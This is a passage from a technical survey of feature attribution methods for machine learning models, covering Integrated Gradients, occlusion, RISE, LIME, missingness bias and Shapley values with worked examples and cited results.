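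They also warn against choosing by eye. They altered images of handwritten digits so that the brightness of the top left corner encoded the answer, and a network learned to rely on that corner. Expected gradients highlighted the corner, but a simple edge detector, which does not use the network, highlighted the digit, as most people would expect a good explanation to do.

### Baselines for text

A language model turns each token into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents it. Integrated Gradients gives each number in the list a score, and the user adds up these scores to get the token's score.

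Sundararajan and colleagues used an embedding of all zeros as the baseline. No real token has this embedding, but they argue that training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings, so in the limit a zero embedding represents an unimportant word. Other researchers use the padding token, which fills unused space in an input. *Real Images, Worse Judgments* replaces the user's words with padding tokens and the picture with a black image, but keeps the surrounding template unchanged. The template tokens therefore score 0, because their embeddings are the same in the baseline and the input.

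Enguehard (2023), in *Sequential Integrated Gradients*, objects that the padding embedding is untrained and could happen to be close to some words. He prefers the mask token, which models such as BERT are trained to treat as a hidden word. He tested three models on three sets of film reviews. One measure, log-odds, is the average change in the log-probability of the predicted class after hiding the 20% of words with the highest scores, so a more negative number is better. For DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, Integrated Gradients scored −0.95 with padding and −1.96 with the mask on one of the datasets. Input times gradient, which uses neither token as a baseline, scored about −0.4 both times, so the improvement seems to come from the baseline and not from a change in the test.

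Most current language models are autoregressive, meaning they predict each token from the earlier ones, and have no mask token. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) uses a mask baseline for a diffusion model, which generates text by filling in masked positions, and notes that autoregressive models have no trained equivalent. In an example from *Jacobian Scopes* (2026), Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline gave early tokens so much weight that they obscured "Columbia", the word that mattered to the meaning.

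### The choice of path

The straight line is only one possible path from the baseline to the input, and the division of attribution between features depends on the path. Completeness holds for any smooth path along which the output doesn't jump, because the total attribution depends only on the two endpoints.

Suppose the path starts at (0, 0) and adds one kind of glove at a time. If the left gloves come first, they add nothing, and the right glove then completes the pair, so the attribution is (0, 1). If the right glove comes first, the attribution is (1, 0). Changing the path reverses the attribution, as changing the baseline did. Sundararajan and colleagues defend the straight-line path mainly because it treats interchangeable features equally.

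Several methods for images use other paths to avoid noisy gradients. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (Kapishnikov et al., 2021) uses the model's gradients to choose the path, changing the least important pixels first. Blur Integrated Gradients starts from a blurred image and gradually sharpens it. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) presents a method that searches for a path around regions with steep gradients. Manifold Integrated Gradients follows a path of realistic images produced by a generative network, so its scores also depend on that network, as *FRInGe* (2026) notes.

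Another option is to keep the line but weight some parts of it more heavily. *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) shows that this generally breaks completeness. In the saturation example, counting the first half of the line twice and ignoring the second would give x a score of 2, although the output rose by only 1.

In text models, the point halfway between the embedding of "good" and the embedding of the padding token usually doesn't correspond to any word. The model never saw such points in training, so its gradients there may have little to do with how it handles language. *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models* (Sanyal and Ren, 2021) introduces a path that stays closer to real words. Starting from the word in the sentence, the method picks a similar word from the vocabulary and adjusts its embedding so that each coordinate lies between those of the original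 word and the baseline. It then repeats the search from the word it picked.

With a padding baseline, this method beat ordinary Integrated Gradients and three other methods in eight of nine combinations of model and dataset. The points still weren't real words, although for DistilBERT on one dataset their average distance from the nearest word fell by about a third, from 0.34 to 0.23. Adding steps made the completeness gap larger because each extra word lengthened the path. Sanyal and Ren had to insert points between the existing ones instead, which cut the gap from 4.9% to 1.9% but made the log-odds result slightly worse, from −1.26 to −1.18. *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (2024) changes the search by spacing points evenly along the straight line and then looking for words near each one.

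Enguehard's results cast doubt on how much staying near real words matters. With the mask as baseline, ordinary Integrated Gradients beat the discretised version on log-odds in all nine combinations. He suggests that the bigger problem is moving every word at once, since the half-changed sentence may mean something very different from the original. His sequential version moves one word at a time from the mask to its real embedding and keeps the rest of the sentence fixed. It beat ordinary Integrated Gradients on log-odds in eight of the nine combinations.

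In Sequential Integrated Gradients, completeness holds separately for each word, so before the final rescaling, a word's score equals the model's output on the full sentence minus its output with that word masked. Running the model twice would give the same number without computing any gradients. The method's good results are therefore evidence that masking single words works well, at least on tests that also hide words.

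The sequential scores do not add up across the sentence. In the glove example, with a baseline of zero, the method removes the left gloves and, separately, the right glove. Each removal reduces the count from one pair to none, so each kind scores 1 and the total is 2 for a single pair.

### Mixture-of-experts models

Many large language models contain mixture-of-experts layers, which break the assumption that the output changes continuously with the input. Such a layer has many blocks, called experts. A router scores the experts for each token, sends the token through the few with the highest scores, and combines their outputs using weights computed from the same scores. The weights change smoothly with the input, but a tiny change in a token's embedding can replace one selected expert with another.

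Integrated Gradients misses changes in output that come from a jump in the function. For example, let f(x) = x when x is below 1 and f(x) = x + 1 otherwise. As x goes from a baseline of 0 to 2, the output rises from 0 to 3. The slope is 1 everywhere except at the jump, so Integrated Gradients gives x an attribution of 2. Using more integration steps does not recover the missing 1.

*The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) measured this problem in OLMoE-1B-7B, a public mixture-of-experts model. The model answered 60 questions from a public dataset in up to 16 tokens each. Nguyen computed Integrated Gradients on the logit of each answer token, with a baseline of zero embeddings, then divided the sum of the absolute completeness gaps over the answer by the sum of the absolute changes in the logits. This ratio can exceed 100% when the attribution sums overshoot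 the logit changes.

He ran the experiment in two ways. In the first, the router selected experts again at every step along the path. In the second, he froze the selection the router had made on the real input, so only those experts' weights could vary.

With fresh routing, the median gap was 56% at 20 steps, 121% at 50 and 47% at 200, so adding steps did not reliably reduce it. At 50 steps, the typical error was larger than the change the attributions were meant to explain. With frozen routing, the median gap fell steadily from 37% at 50 steps to 17% at 200. Freezing the routing reduced the gap for all 60 questions at 50 steps and for 57 of them at 200.

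Only the treatment of routing differed, so this is good evidence that expert selection causes much of the gap. Nguyen also ran his code on a linear model, where it matched the exact scores to within 0.001%, so a programming error is unlikely. Small trials on two other models, Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B and Mixtral-8x7B, also showed large, erratic gaps with fresh routing. Freezing the routing changed those gaps considerably but did not make them small and stable.

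Freezing the routing also has a drawback, because the scores then describe a model in which the input cannot affect which experts handle a token, and they leave out that part of the input's influence.

For comparison, Nguyen tested Steerling-8B, a diffusion language model that fixes the order for filling in masked tokens when it generates text. For one version, the gap fell from 72% at 8 steps to 13% at 2,048, with small rises on the way. The two models differ in many other respects, so the comparison is only weak evidence for the explanation. It still shows how inaccurate 8 steps can be even without changes in routing.

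The scores from the mixture-of-experts model were still informative about which tokens mattered. Nguyen deleted tokens in order of their scores, and in a second test added them back in that order. The ranking beat random orders for 91% of the explained tokens in the deletion test and 78% in the insertion test. The size of the completeness gap correlated only weakly with how well a ranking performed (−0.26 and −0.22).

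Beating a random order is easy, but Enguehard's figures for BERT also suggest that a ranking can be useful before the attributions add up accurately. Going from 50 to 250 steps cut the average error in their sum from 0.30 to 0.06, while the log-odds result barely changed, from −0.98 to −1.00. An inaccurate sum is a bigger problem for interpreting the size of individual scores. When the error is around half of the total change in the logit, a score of 2 is not good evidence that a token raised the logit by 2, even if the token is correctly ranked at the top.

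## Removing features and fitting local models

Another way to measure a feature's contribution is to remove the feature and run the model again. This needs no gradients, so it works for discontinuous functions such as decision trees, and for commercial models that return only an output. The features can be pixels, table columns or the words of a prompt. But most models cannot run with a feature missing. An image classifier needs a value for every pixel, so removing a pixel means putting some other value in its place.

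*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) describes 26 existing methods by how they remove features, which output they measure, and how they summarise the changes in that output.

Many methods remove features by replacing their original values with zeros, grey or a blur. Some of these replacements remove only part of the information. For example, blurring a photograph hides fine detail but leaves a mountain recognisable.

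The output is usually the logit or probability of one class, but it can also be the accuracy of the prediction, given the true answer. Suppose a model wrongly rates a reliable borrower as risky because of their postcode. The postcode gets a positive score if the output is the predicted risk, and a negative score if the output is accuracy.

A summary is necessary because n features can be present or absent in 2^n combinations, which is over a million for 20 features. Let u(S) be the output when only the features in S are present. In the glove example with two left gloves and one right glove, and an empty drawer as the baseline, u is 1 when both kinds are present and 0 for the other three combinations.

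### Occlusion

Occlusion removes one feature at a time:

score of i = u(all features) − u(all features except i)

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square across photographs and recorded the classifier's output at each position. When the square covered a Pomeranian's face, the probability of "Pomeranian" fell sharply and the top label became "tennis ball", because the picture also contained a ball. In a photograph of a car, the strongest response in the last convolutional layer came from some lettering, but the classifier's output was most sensitive to the wheel. The part of an image that activates a layer most strongly is therefore not always the part that most affects the output.

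Occlusion gives the gloves (1, 1), which counts the single pair twice, as Sequential Integrated Gradients did. This happens because the two kinds of glove interact. A pair needs both kinds, so removing either one destroys the same pair. Occlusion makes the opposite error on the saturated sum described earlier, where both features score 0 because either is enough on its own.

### RISE

Removing features in random groups exposes the model to many more combinations. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, start with a 7 × 7 grid of zeros and ones, each equally likely. They enlarge it smoothly, shift it by a random amount and multiply the photograph by it, which darkens some regions. A pixel's score is the average output over the masks that keep it:

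score of pixel p = E[f(x ⊙ M) | M(p) = 1]

Here M is a random mask and ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The coarse grid avoids speckled masks, which can change a classifier's output erratically, and it reduces the number of samples needed. Petsiuk and colleagues still used 4,000 masks per image for one network and 8,000 for another, and some of their maps were noisy. For comparison, sliding a 64-pixel square across a 224-pixel image in steps of 8 takes 441 runs of the network.

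The RISE paper investigates why a classifier found a cow in a photograph of sheep. The RISE map for "cow" highlighted the one black sheep.

In the glove example, half of the masks that keep the left gloves also keep the right one, so the left gloves score 0.5, as does the right glove. If the drawer also contains a scarf, the scarf scores 0.25, the average output over all the combinations, even though it has no effect on the number of pairs. Covert and colleagues trace this to the fact that RISE leaves out the masks that hide a feature. Subtracting the average output over those masks gives the Banzhaf value, originally a measure of voting power, which would be 0 for the scarf and still 0.5 for each kind of glove. RISE scores can therefore rank pixels, but a positive score does not show that a pixel raised the output.

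### Learned masks

A program can also search for an informative mask. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, look for the smallest deletion that makes the classifier lose the object. They give each pixel a mask value between 0 (delete) and 1 (keep) and use gradient descent to minimise

λ · Σp (1 − m(p)) + f(x altered by m)

The first term is the penalty for deleting pixels, and the second is the probability of the class. A reversed version finds the smallest region that preserves the prediction.

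The two versions can give different answers. For the gloves, the deletion search can remove either the left gloves or the right one, and the choice is arbitrary. The preservation search has to keep some of both. If it allows fractions, it keeps the right glove and half the left ones, which correctly discards the spare.

In practice, the search often finds unnatural images that confuse the classifier. One of Fong and Vedaldi's early masks created swirls around the rim of a cup, and another added sharp marks to the sky when it should have deleted a pole. Fong and Vedaldi reduced the problem by blurring regions instead of filling them with a constant colour, penalising irregular masks, and shifting the image slightly at random during the search.

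This method has the advantage that users can check its results directly. Another method had highlighted a truck's back bumper, but when Fong and Vedaldi covered the bumper, the probability of "truck" rose from 0.717 to 0.850.

The weight λ is awkward to choose because it sets the trade-off between making the mask smaller and making the probability lower. *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (2019) replaces it with a fixed area. For each of several areas, the method finds the mask that maximises the output, then selects the smallest mask that reaches a chosen output level.

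### LIME

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), fits a simple model to the outputs of a more complicated one. It first divides the input into parts that a person can recognise, such as words or patches of similar pixels. It then removes random sets of these parts and runs the complicated model on each altered input. Finally, it fits a linear model that predicts the output from which parts are present, giving more weight to altered inputs that are closer to the original. Each part's coefficient in the linear model is its attribution score.

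In general, LIME chooses the model g that minimises

L(f, g, πx) + Ω(g)

where L measures how badly g imitates f near the input x, and Ω is a penalty for complexity. For linear models, Ribeiro and colleagues use

L(f, g, πx) = Σ πx(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))², with πx(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²)

Here z is an altered input, and z′ is a list of ones and zeros that records which parts it still has. D is a distance, and the width σ determines how quickly the weights fall as D grows. The penalty Ω is infinite if g uses more than K parts and zero otherwise. Finding the best K parts exactly is too slow, so the program selects them with the lasso, a regression method that sets many coefficients to zero, and then refits their coefficients by least squares.

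LIME greys out at least one whole patch in every altered photograph, so its "local" covers much larger changes than the small ones a gradient describes.

LIME can expose bad models. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish posts about atheism from posts about Christianity, and it was 94% accurate on held-out posts. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting", a quirk of the dataset that would not help it elsewhere. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, 99% of them in the atheism class.

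Fitting an unweighted linear model to the four glove combinations gives

g = −0.25 + 0.5 · (left present) + 0.5 · (right present)

The linear model predicts −0.25 pairs for an empty drawer, 0.25 for either kind alone and 0.75 for both. The true numbers are 0, 0, 0 and 1, so every prediction is wrong by 0.25. The error again comes from the interaction, because the output is the product of the two on/off values. A linear model has no term for a product, so it spreads the error evenly over the four cases.

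These two coefficients happen to add up to the one pair, but the coefficients don't add up to the output in larger interactions. If a machine needs three parts to produce an output of 1, the unweighted fit gives each part 0.25, for a total of 0.75, while occlusion gives each part 1, for a total of 3.

Covert and colleagues proved that LIME's linear fit, without the sparsity penalty, gives the same result as occlusion when it counts only the full input and the inputs with one feature missing. Weighting all combinations of features equally gives the Banzhaf value. Another weighting gives Shapley values, which average each feature's effect over all subsets of the other features and always sum to the difference between the model's output with all features and its output with none.

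### How much LIME's scores move

The width σ can therefore change the scores a good deal. Suppose the distance D is the square root of the number of kinds of glove removed, and every combination is sampled equally often. Each kind then scores 1/(1 + e^(−1/σ²)), which is 0.98 for a width of 0.5, 0.73 for a width of 1 and 0.56 for a width of 2. The total falls from 1.96 to 1.12 although the model and the input stay the same. Collecting more samples does not remove these differences, because each score is correct for its width.

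Random sampling adds a separate error. Suppose LIME draws ten unweighted samples and gets both kinds three times, left gloves alone four times, the right glove alone once and neither twice. The fit gives 0.36 to the left gloves and 0.72 to the right one. Swapping the counts for left alone and right alone would swap the scores and reverse the ranking. When the number of unweighted samples, N, is larger, the standard error of each score is about 0.5/√N, or 0.05 for 100 samples and 0.007 for 5,000.

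Ribeiro and colleagues describe LIME as "fairly robust to sampling noise" because it gives distant samples little weight. It may be less robust with dozens of patches and a narrow width, since few samples may then have much weight and patches with similar scores can easily swap ranks. Running LIME again with new samples reveals this error, but it shows the effect of the width only if the user changes that too.

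The computing time per sample also varies between models. Ribeiro and colleagues explained a prediction by 1,000 decision trees in under 3 seconds on a laptop, using 5,000 samples. Explaining a prediction by a large image network took them about 10 minutes.

### Inputs unlike the training data

The main objection to all these methods is that they run the model on strange inputs, such as photographs with parts blacked out, so the scores may describe behaviour that never occurs in normal use. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of an oval region of a photograph shown on a plain background, which a classifier may label "balloon" because of its outline.

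In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) describe a classifier that correctly found a tumour in a brain scan. When they blacked out irrelevant regions, its answer changed to "healthy", although the tumour was still visible. A removal method would wrongly treat those regions as evidence of a tumour.

This distortion, called missingness bias, can ruin an explanation. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) found that blacking out pixels pushed predictions towards unrelated classes. The resulting LIME explanations were inconsistent and indistinguishable from random ones.

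Researchers usually measure the bias by comparing how often the model predicts each class on altered and on normal inputs:

bias = Σc q(c) · log(q(c)/p(c))

where q(c) is the frequency of class c on the altered inputs and p(c) its frequency on the normal ones. If a classifier predicts "tumour" for 50% of normal scans but only 10% of masked ones, the bias is about 0.37.

This measure is flawed because removing evidence should sometimes change the frequencies. Suppose 60% of scans show a tumour. The best guess for a completely black scan is always "tumour", so an ideal classifier would have a bias of 0.51 on black scans. The measure can also miss errors. If masking changes equal numbers of answers from "healthy" to "tumour" and from "tumour" to "healthy", the frequencies stay the same and the bias is zero.

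Unusual inputs also make it possible to deceive explanation methods. Sridhar and colleagues cite work on models designed to hide their use of race or gender. A lender's model could discriminate against real applicants but switch to a harmless rule whenever it receives an implausible combination of features. LIME would then mostly describe the harmless rule.

The objection is weaker if the user wants to know how the function behaves on any input, realistic or not. For the linear loan model, setting debt to zero reveals the correct coefficient even if every past applicant had some debt. The same test is not guaranteed to work on a neural network, which can behave completely differently on strange inputs than on normal ones.

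### Replacing features with plausible values

One remedy is to replace the removed features with realistic content. A generative model can fill a hole in a photograph based on the rest of the image. Covert and colleagues report that this improved several removal methods, including occlusion and LIME, on many measures. But the generator's mistakes then affect the scores. If a tumour is removed from a scan and the generator paints it back in, the tumour will seem unimportant.

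Another remedy is to marginalise, which means averaging the output over many possible values of the missing features. The simplest version takes those values from random rows of the dataset, regardless of the remaining features. This can produce impossible combinations, such as a ten-year-old with 20 years of work experience. The conditional version uses only values that are plausible given the remaining features. Sarpong and Commey note that the two versions agree only when the features are independent.

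The conditional version avoids impossible inputs, but it can hide what the model does. Suppose a model outputs x1 and ignores x2, but x2 is always a copy of x1 in the data. Both features are 1 in the input being explained, and 0 and 1 are equally common in the data. The simple version gives occlusion scores of 0.5 for x1 and 0 for x2, which correctly identifies the feature the model uses. However, computing the score for x1 requires running the model on the combination (0, 1), which never occurs in the data.

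With the conditional version, x2 = 1 implies x1 = 1, so removing x1 changes nothing and both occlusion scores are 0. An unweighted linear fit gives each feature 0.25, including the one the model ignores.

Covert and colleagues prove that only the conditional version is consistent with both the laws of probability and the true distribution of the data. They recommend it for studying relationships in the data, including hidden reliance on a sensitive attribute, but accept that other kinds of removal may be better for studying the model's own calculation. The example above supports this division, so no single way of removing features suits both purposes.

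### Preparing the model for missing features

Some models can skip a missing region. Vision transformers divide an image into patches and treat each as a token, so a user can drop the tokens of the removed region. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* reports that this substantially reduces the bias. In examples from *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025), vision transformers classified images correctly after losing tokens, while a convolutional network misclassified the masked versions. Using a vision transformer does not help if the user paints the patches black instead of dropping their tokens, as in the brain scan example, where the classifier was also a vision transformer.

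Built-in support for missing values does not always help. In tests by Sridhar and colleagues on two tables of medical data, the bias got worse with the missing-value option of XGBoost, a popular program for building decision trees.

A more general approach hides random features during training, so that the model learns to predict without them. If the original model is already trained, a second model can learn to match its outputs from masked inputs. Covert and colleagues prove that, with suitable training objectives, an ideal model of either kind gives the same outputs as conditional marginalisation. Such a model therefore has the same problem with copied features. The second model's own errors also become part of the explanation.

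Sridhar and colleagues propose MCal, a correction that needs much less computation than retraining. It leaves the model unchanged and adjusts its logits z to Wz + b. They choose W and b, which contain only six numbers for two classes, so that the corrected prediction on a masked input matches the original prediction on the full input. On eight medical datasets of images, text and tables, MCal often reduced the bias more than retraining did. It also improved LIME and SHAP rankings of brain-scan regions on a test of whether the top regions were enough to preserve the prediction.

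These results suggest that much of the shift in class frequencies is easy to correct, though a smaller shift does not prove that the attributions are right. MCal uses only the logits, so if hiding the tumour and hiding an irrelevant region produce the same logits, it applies the same correction to both inputs, even though only one has lost important evidence.

In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Guide Labs uses a stricter definition of a faithful attribution. The scores must predict the effects of a stated set of changes to within a stated error, and the model's training must have covered those changes. By this standard, replacing words with a mask token is invalid for a model that was never trained on that token, even if the scores look sensible.

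Guide Labs' diffusion model, Steerling-8B, meets the training condition for masks because the proportion of masked tokens varies from none to all during training. Its input attribution method is therefore occlusion, which scores an input token by taking the output token's logit and subtracting its logit when that input token is masked.

The training condition seems too strict as a definition, since the linear loan model responds correctly to changes that were not in its training data. It is more convincing as a safeguard for neural networks, where nobody can check every response in advance. But it does not solve the problem of interactions. A model could train on every combination of missing gloves and learn the correct number of pairs for each, and occlusion would still give (1, 1). These scores add up to 2, but removing both kinds of glove lowers the output by only 1.

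## Shapley values and SHAP

Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, which studies how players should divide what they earn together. In feature attribution, the players are the features, and the value of a subset S is u(S), the model's output when only those features are present. The amount to divide among them is the output with all features present minus the output with none.

The difficulty is that a feature's contribution depends on which others are already present. Shapley's solution lets the features arrive one at a time, credits each with the change in output when it arrives, and averages over all possible orders. As a formula, the score of feature i among n features is

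φi = Σ [|S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [u(S ∪ {i}) − u(S)]

where the sum runs over all subsets S that do not contain i, and |S| is the number of features in S. There are n! orders, and the fraction is the share of them in which i arrives immediately after the features in S.

The gloves can arrive in only two orders. The marginal contributions are (0, 1) if the left gloves arrive first and (1, 0) if the right glove does. The Shapley values are the average of the two, (0.5, 0.5).

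Integrated Gradients gives (0, 1) for the same input and baseline because right gloves are scarcer than left gloves all along the straight line between them. Shapley values use only the outputs at (0, 0), (2, 0), (0, 1) and (2, 1), none of which would change without the spare left glove. This makes Shapley values less sensitive to small changes in the input. If the function accepts fractions, Integrated Gradients switches from (0, 1) at the input (1.01, 1) to (1, 0) at (1, 1.01), while the Shapley values stay at (0.5, 0.5). However, Shapley values don't show that a second right glove would make another pair and a third left glove would not.

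The division also depends on what counts as a feature. If each of the three gloves is a separate feature, the right glove completes a pair unless it arrives first, so it gets the credit in four of the six orders and scores 2/3. Each left glove completes the pair in one order and scores 1/6. Together, the left gloves get 1/3 instead of 1/2.

### SHAP and KernelSHAP

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which defines u(S) as the model's expected output given the values of the features in S. With no features present, this is the average output, so the scores add up to the prediction minus the average. Lundberg and Lee pointed out that LIME, DeepLIFT and several other methods also explain a prediction as a sum of one number per feature. They then used a uniqueness theorem from game theory to argue that these numbers should be Shapley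 values.

For a linear model with independent features, a feature's SHAP score is its weight times the difference between its value and its average. The first loan applicant's scores are therefore (6, −4) again.

Other models may need an output for each of the 2^n subsets. One way to reduce the work is to sample random orders and average the contributions. Lundberg and Lee's alternative, KernelSHAP, uses the same kind of regression as LIME but gives each subset the weight

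(n − 1) / (C(n, |S|) · |S| · (n − |S|))

where C(n, |S|) is the number of subsets of that size. The weight is infinite for the empty set and the full set, which forces the linear model to match both of those outputs exactly. Lundberg and Lee proved that with these weights the coefficients are the Shapley values.

For the gloves, the two scores must add up to 1. Either glove alone gives an output of 0, and the two cases have equal weight, so the regression pulls both scores equally towards 0 and gives each glove 0.5. For the machine that needs three parts, KernelSHAP gives each part 1/3, while LIME's unweighted fit gave 0.25. With 15 features, KernelSHAP gives a subset of one feature 1,716 times the weight of a subset of seven.

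In practice, KernelSHAP samples subsets too. Lundberg and Lee report that fitting all the scores together takes fewer runs of the model than estimating each one separately. The estimates can still be poor. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) compared rankings from the SHAP software with exact rankings for 3,200 inputs that had 6 to 10 on/off features. The software got the full ranking right for 3.5% of the inputs, and for about 71% it put more than four pairs of features in the wrong order. A perfect ranking is a strict standard, since ten features form 45 pairs and features with nearly equal scores easily swap places. But there is little reason to sample with models this small, because ten features have only 1,024 subsets.

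### Filling in the absent features

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional removal, which accounts for correlations between features. To make the calculation practical, they assumed the features were independent, so KernelSHAP fills in absent features from random rows of the data. The literature usually calls this independent removal "interventional", although *Rational Shapley Values* (2021) reserves that word for a third option based on a causal model.

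The difference matters when features are correlated. Suppose a lender's model outputs 1 for homeowners and 0 for everyone else, ignoring the applicant's postcode. Half of all applicants live in the north of the city, where 80% own a home, and half live in the south, where 20% do, so the model's average output is 0.5. For a homeowner from the north, the Shapley values divide the increase of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 between home ownership and postcode.

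| Features present | Output with independent removal | Output with conditional removal |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| home ownership | 1 | 1 |
| postcode | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| both | 1 | 1 |

With independent removal, home ownership contributes 0.5 in either order and postcode contributes nothing, so their scores are 0.5 and 0. With conditional removal, postcode contributes 0.3 if it is added first, because it makes home ownership more likely, and home ownership then contributes the other 0.2. If home ownership is added first, it contributes the full 0.5 and postcode contributes nothing. The averages are 0.35 for home ownership and 0.15 for postcode, even though the model never uses postcode.

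*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) named this disagreement and concluded that neither choice is right in general. Independent removal is true to the model because a feature the model ignores always scores 0. An applicant who wants to know whether moving house would help needs this version. It also suits a developer who wants to reproduce the model's decision boundary. *Rational Shapley Values* notes that such a developer may not mind impossible inputs such as teenage grandmothers.

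Conditional removal is true to the data because it credits features for the information they carry. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) describes a study of gene expression in blood cancer in which conditional scores identified more of the true underlying variables. Conditional scores can also reveal proxies. If the northern postcode stands for a protected group, the score of 0.15 shows an auditor that home ownership carries information about membership of that group, a link that independent removal would miss.

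However, as with the copied feature in the previous section, a conditional score cannot show whether the model uses the feature directly, so it seems best to report both kinds of score. Here the independent scores are 0.5 for home ownership and 0 for postcode, and accounting for the correlation moves 0.15 from home ownership to postcode.

Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, call the choice between conditional and independent removal a catch-22. Conditional removal requires a model of how the features depend on one another, for every subset of features. Independent removal avoids this but runs the model on impossible inputs, for example when it replaces a feature that is always the product of two others and leaves those two unchanged.

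### When exact values are feasible

Shapley values can be practical to calculate exactly when the model's structure makes it unnecessary to go through every subset of features. TreeSHAP uses the structure of decision trees, which apply a series of tests to the features and store an output at the end of each branch. When a test involves an absent feature, one version follows both branches and weights each by the share of training examples that took it. Another version uses independent removal.

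The branch-weighting version is meant to compute conditional scores but does not always do so. Kumar and colleagues note that a tree holds no information about features it never splits on, so these features score 0. A tree that splits only on home ownership would give postcode a score of 0, although the exact conditional score is 0.15.

Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values*, worked out which combinations of model, data and removal rule allow exact computation in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Independent removal allows it for decision trees and linear models, even when the features depend on each other in complicated ways. Conditional removal on an ordinary dataset is NP-hard for the same models, so a polynomial-time algorithm for it would also provide one for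 a large class of problems that have no known polynomial-time algorithm.

Exact Shapley values for a tree ensemble can be easy or hard to compute, depending on how the ensemble combines its trees. If the model adds up the trees' outputs, a program can compute the Shapley values for each tree separately and add them up. This doesn't work if the model outputs the class that wins a majority vote, and exact computation is then hard with either removal rule. A classifier's score can therefore be much easier to explain exactly than the decision based on it.

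Computing exact Shapley values for neural networks is hard even with a single fixed baseline. Marzouk, Bassan and Katz (2025) note in *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* that it is already hard for one sigmoid neuron with on/off inputs. They also find that, for networks whose weights and activations can only be +1 or −1, the problem is still hard with a single hidden layer but takes polynomial time when the width (the number of units in a layer) is fixed, however deep the network is. The exponent in the time bound can grow with the width, so this result mainly helps with narrow networks.

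*When is the Computation of a Feature Attribution Method Tractable?* (2025) shows that computing SHAP values and computing a model's expected outputs are equally hard, up to polynomial factors. If a model's average output is hard to compute, its exact SHAP values are too.

*Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) lists exact methods for several other structured models, including Gaussian processes and graph neural networks. *Verified SHAP* (2026) computes guaranteed upper and lower bounds on the exact Shapley values for neural networks. None of these hardness results rules out approximation by sampling, which remains the usual approach for large networks.

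### Copies, products and peaks

Kumar and colleagues also object to how Shapley values divide credit among features. With conditional removal, adding a redundant column can change the scores of all the other features. Suppose a model outputs 1 for applicants who have both a job and a bank account, and 0 for everyone else. If half of all people have a job and half have a bank account, independently, the average output is 0.25. The output for an approved applicant is 0.75 above average, and this difference is split equally, so each feature gets 0.375.

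Now the bank adds a second column that repeats the bank account column. The model's decisions stay the same, but the job's score rises to 0.417 and each account column gets 0.167. If one of the copies were a sensitive attribute and the other a harmless-looking proxy, two fairness audits of the same model could produce different figures just because one listed the proxy. Independent removal avoids this if the model ignores the extra column, because that column then scores 0 and the other scores don't change.

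One reply is to stop counting all orders equally. Asymmetric Shapley values average only over orders in which causes come before their effects. If the original account column causes the copy, the copy always comes later and scores 0. Kumar and colleagues state that the other scores then return to what they were without the copy. This isn't true if the three remaining orders have equal weight, because the job still gets 0.417 and the original account column gets 0.333. Kumar and colleagues also consider it a significant limitation that the scores depend so much on the user's causal assumptions.

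Asymmetric Shapley values have a computational advantage. *Beyond Shapley* (2026) studies data in which one variable influences all the others, which are otherwise independent. For such data, ordinary conditional Shapley values are hard to compute even for very simple models, but asymmetric ones are feasible to compute for decision trees.

Another objection is that two features can have equal Shapley values even when the output is much more sensitive to one than the other. This can happen even with independent features. For example, if f(x1, x2) = x1 · x2 and the features are independent and both average 0, the output at (10, 0.1) is 1. Knowing only one feature gives an expected output of 0, so each feature scores 0.5, as in the glove example. Yet adding 0.1 to x2 would double the output, while adding 0.1 to x1 would raise it by only 1%.

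A model with a single feature shows the problem for recourse. Let f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)², where x has mean 0 and variance 1. The average output is 0, and a person with x = 1 gets the maximum output of 2, so the Shapley value of x is 2. Any change to x would lower this person's output, though they might take the positive value to mean that a higher x would raise it.

Giving both features equal credit for the product is reasonable when explaining how the output came to exceed its average, since neither feature has any effect alone. In both examples, the error is treating a feature's share of the credit for an existing output as a prediction of what changing that feature would do. Users do make such errors. Kumar and colleagues cite a study in which many data scientists misunderstood SHAP's output and still relied on it to decide whether a model was ready for use.

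### Irrelevant features with high scores

Huang and Marques-Silva argue that Shapley values fail even as a measure of how important each feature is to a single prediction. They call a set of features sufficient if fixing them at their current values guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other features take. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one sufficient set that would stop being sufficient if any feature were removed from it, and irrelevant otherwise.

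For example, suppose a model with three binary inputs outputs x2 if x1 = 1 and x3 if x1 = 0, and all inputs are equally likely. At the input (1, 0, 1), the output is 0, and x3 is irrelevant because x1 and x2 alone guarantee that output. The Shapley value of x3 is still 1/8, because in some orders x3 is added before x1, when the output could still depend on x3.

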